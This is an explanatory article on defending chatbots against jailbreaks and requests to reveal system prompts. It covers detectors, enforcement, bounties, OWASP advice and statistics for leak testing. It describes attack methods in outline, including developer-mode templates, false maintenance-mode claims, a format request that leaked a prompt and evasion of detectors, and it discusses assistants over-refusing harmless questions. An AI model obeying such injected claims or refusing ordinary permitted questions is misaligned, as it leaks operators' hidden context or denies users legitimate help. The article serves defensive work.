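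Even a very low false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million messages contain a jailbreak. A detector with the best results above would catch nearly all 100, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

Retraining didn't prepare the detector for a new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two types of jailbreak made by automated search, counting only prompts that had produced harmful answers. It caught 10 per cent of one type and 14 per cent of the other.

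A second method, which they call active monitoring, caught 51 and 79 per cent. It starts when the main model gives a harmful answer. Software separates the question from the text around it, then puts ten other forbidden questions into that text and sends them to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a reusable jailbreak. This could expose a developer-mode template whatever the mode is called. However, the researchers set the method to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

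A general-purpose model can also act as a detector. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 conversations in which students had jailbroken a small model, and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9 per cent of the attempts, and 78.0 per cent when the prompt included the researchers' classification of techniques. With the classification, it caught 13 attempts it had otherwise missed and missed two it had otherwise caught, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The test contained no harmless conversations, so a detector that called every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100 per cent.

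The experiment provides little evidence about debug-mode requests in particular. Only 11 of the students' successful conversations used any form of privilege escalation, and the researchers left out the tasks that involved extracting the system prompt or a hidden word.

Some builders rely on a list of forbidden phrases, which is weaker than a trained detector. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against such lists in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. A shop that blocked the words "debug mode" would also block a customer asking how to take a smart lamp out of debug mode.

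### Account enforcement and bounties

A classifier usually judges one conversation, but a provider can also look at an account's history. Someone who sends 50 versions of a developer-mode template in an hour looks different from someone who asks once out of curiosity. The provider can then warn the user, limit the account or close it. When Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code while pretending to do defensive testing, it banned the accounts it identified.

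Providers have also used warnings to discourage disclosure requests. In September 2024, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had emailed users who tried to find out about the hidden reasoning of its o1 models, threatening to withdraw their access. Providers can act on a request whether or not it worked. But enforcement can also punish honest researchers, and a determined attacker may open another account.

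Bounty programmes give researchers permission to look for weaknesses and a reason to report them. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute have called such programmes a useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are much more critical of these programmes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They write that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade their findings by criteria they couldn't see.

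Anthropic had also opened a separate programme for cyberattack jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5. It paid nothing, but anyone could take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement and could publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excluded jailbreaks from their security reporting programmes. Google's stated reason was that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples.

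Both writers have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, including one to xAI in October 2025 that received only an automated reply, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Their complaint about legal risk is still serious, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the providers' usage rules, and legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

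Most debug-mode requests would earn nothing under these programmes, because outputs such as a rude limerick or a leaked system prompt have nothing to do with weapons. If a request exposed another customer's order, that would be an ordinary data breach, which the company's usual security team should handle.

### Publishing the system prompt

A provider can make some disclosure requests pointless by publishing the system prompt. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt caused the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

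The xAI case illustrates the main argument for publishing system prompts. A prompt can change what millions of people read, and outsiders who can see it may notice a political instruction or a commercial bias. Publication also lets journalists check whether a supposed leak is real. Staff who know the public will read the prompt are less likely to put a password in it.

The main argument against publishing a prompt is commercial, since competitors could copy one that was carefully written. Another is security, because attackers can search published rules for exceptions to exploit. A provider may also have legitimate short-term secrets, such as the name of an unreleased product.

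Keeping the system prompt secret provides less security than it seems to. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a list of risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, notes that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the application. Secrecy may slow them down, but the application should remain safe when the prompt is exposed.

A provider's published prompt may not include everything the model reads, such as tool descriptions or retrieved documents, and users can't easily confirm that it matches what the provider is running. It also doesn't show what the furniture shop has told its own assistant.

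### What application builders can do

OWASP advises builders not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It recommends storing passwords, access keys, database names and user permissions in systems the model can't read directly.

One of OWASP's examples is a bank whose system prompt tells its chatbot that customers may transfer no more than $5,000 a day. If the prompt leaks, attackers learn the limit. The more serious flaw would be relying on the prompt alone to enforce the limit, because a customer might persuade the model to ignore it. If the bank's payment system rejects larger transfers, a customer cannot exceed the limit by reading the prompt or by falsely claiming that the chatbot is in maintenance mode.

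A debug switch should be on the server too, behind a staff login instead of a phrase in the chat. After checking an employee's permissions, the furniture shop's server could show him the assistant's instructions and logs on a separate page, record that he used the switch, and turn it off after an hour.

The shop's server should also control what reaches the customer's screen. It can send the text of the final answer and discard tool calls, agent names, retrieved documents and classifier results. In Quarkslab's reconstruction of its attack on a support assistant, the server passed the model's output straight to the user.

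Removing those records isn't enough if the model copies a tool result into its answer, so each tool should return as little as possible. If a customer asks when her sofa will arrive, the order system can give the model a delivery date without the staff notes, supplier's price or warehouse address. The tool should take the customer's identity from her login, because the model might accept a false one typed into the chat.

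The shop can also filter the model's output. OWASP prefers an independent check to an instruction telling the model to keep its prompt private, since a model may not always obey. Unlike an outsider, the shop's server has the real prompt and can compare every answer with it. It might block any answer that repeats 20 consecutive words from the prompt. This would miss a translation, a paraphrase or a single short fact, such as the day of the sale, so the sale shouldn't be in the prompt until the shop is ready to announce it.

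David C gives a more general reason for putting these controls in ordinary software. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. He thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, so he recommends fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do. He writes that a language model may be the wrong tool if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

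He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. For example, the shop's assistant should be unable to issue refunds while it reads a stranger's product review. A review that claims the assistant is in maintenance mode may still distort its answer, but it can't trigger a refund.

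Builders should keep enough records to notice an attack before it succeeds. David C suggests logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their method and failed calls may be an early sign. These logs contain the hidden context, so builders would have to restrict who can read them.

The application can also leak a system prompt without involving the model. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026) describes a flaw in one version of Open WebUI, a program for running a chat interface. When an ordinary user logged in, the program requested a list of models, and the reply included the system prompts that an administrator had written. Refusal training and output classifiers could not have stopped this, because the text never passed through the model.

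### Testing a product

To recognise a real leak, a tester can put a different harmless, made-up code in each piece of hidden context, such as the system prompt and a test customer's record. If a code appears in an answer, the answer contains real hidden context, and the tester can tell which piece it came from. She also needs to check for paraphrased facts, since the model could reveal the sale without repeating the code.

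Because a model's answers vary, one failed attempt is weak evidence. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of causing a leak, the chance of no leaks in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest leak rate that is still reasonably consistent with n failures is the one that would produce such a run 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 129 failures, this gives about 2.3 per cent. The same equation also shows how likely a test is to find a rare leak.

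| Identical attempts | Highest likely leak rate if none leaks (95% bound) | Chance of at least one leak if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 73% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 87% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | More than 99.9% |

If a leak occurs in 1 per cent of attempts, even a tester who makes 200 attempts has about a 13 per cent chance of missing it. On a popular website, a leak that rare could still happen every day.

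The calculation applies only when someone repeats the same request in a fresh session each time. Quarkslab's testers failed 130 times before attempt 131 worked, but they kept changing their method. Their first 129 failures don't show that the chance of a leak was below 2.3 per cent, because the attempts didn't share one probability. Many of them may have had no chance of working, while the format request that eventually worked had a high one.

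Suppose one in ten kinds of request always causes a leak and the rest never do. A tester who picks ten kinds at random and tries each 13 times makes 130 attempts but samples only ten kinds, so she has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing every kind that causes a leak. If all 130 attempts were of different kinds, the chance of missing them all would be about one in a million.

She should therefore report how many kinds of request she tried and how many times she repeated each one. Repeating a request shows how reliably it fails, and trying more kinds reduces the chance that an untested one will succeed. Neither number gives a leak rate for a real attacker, who learns from each failure instead of choosing requests at random. Paying people to keep revising their requests is a better way to test for that kind of attack.

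The same test should include harmless messages that look like debug-mode requests. A customer might ask what a debug flag does, why a website displays an error code, or how to reset a smart lamp stuck in maintenance mode. Other messages should combine a claimed debug mode with an ordinary question. If the model refuses, sending the question again without the claim shows whether the claim caused the refusal.

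If the assistant refuses 6 of 200 harmless questions, the measured rate is 3 per cent, and the true rate is probably between about 1 and 6 per cent. The tester should record whether the model, a classifier or the shop's own filter stopped each answer, because each has a different remedy. She should also repeat the harmless questions after every change to the defences, since an assistant that refuses everything would pass the leak test.
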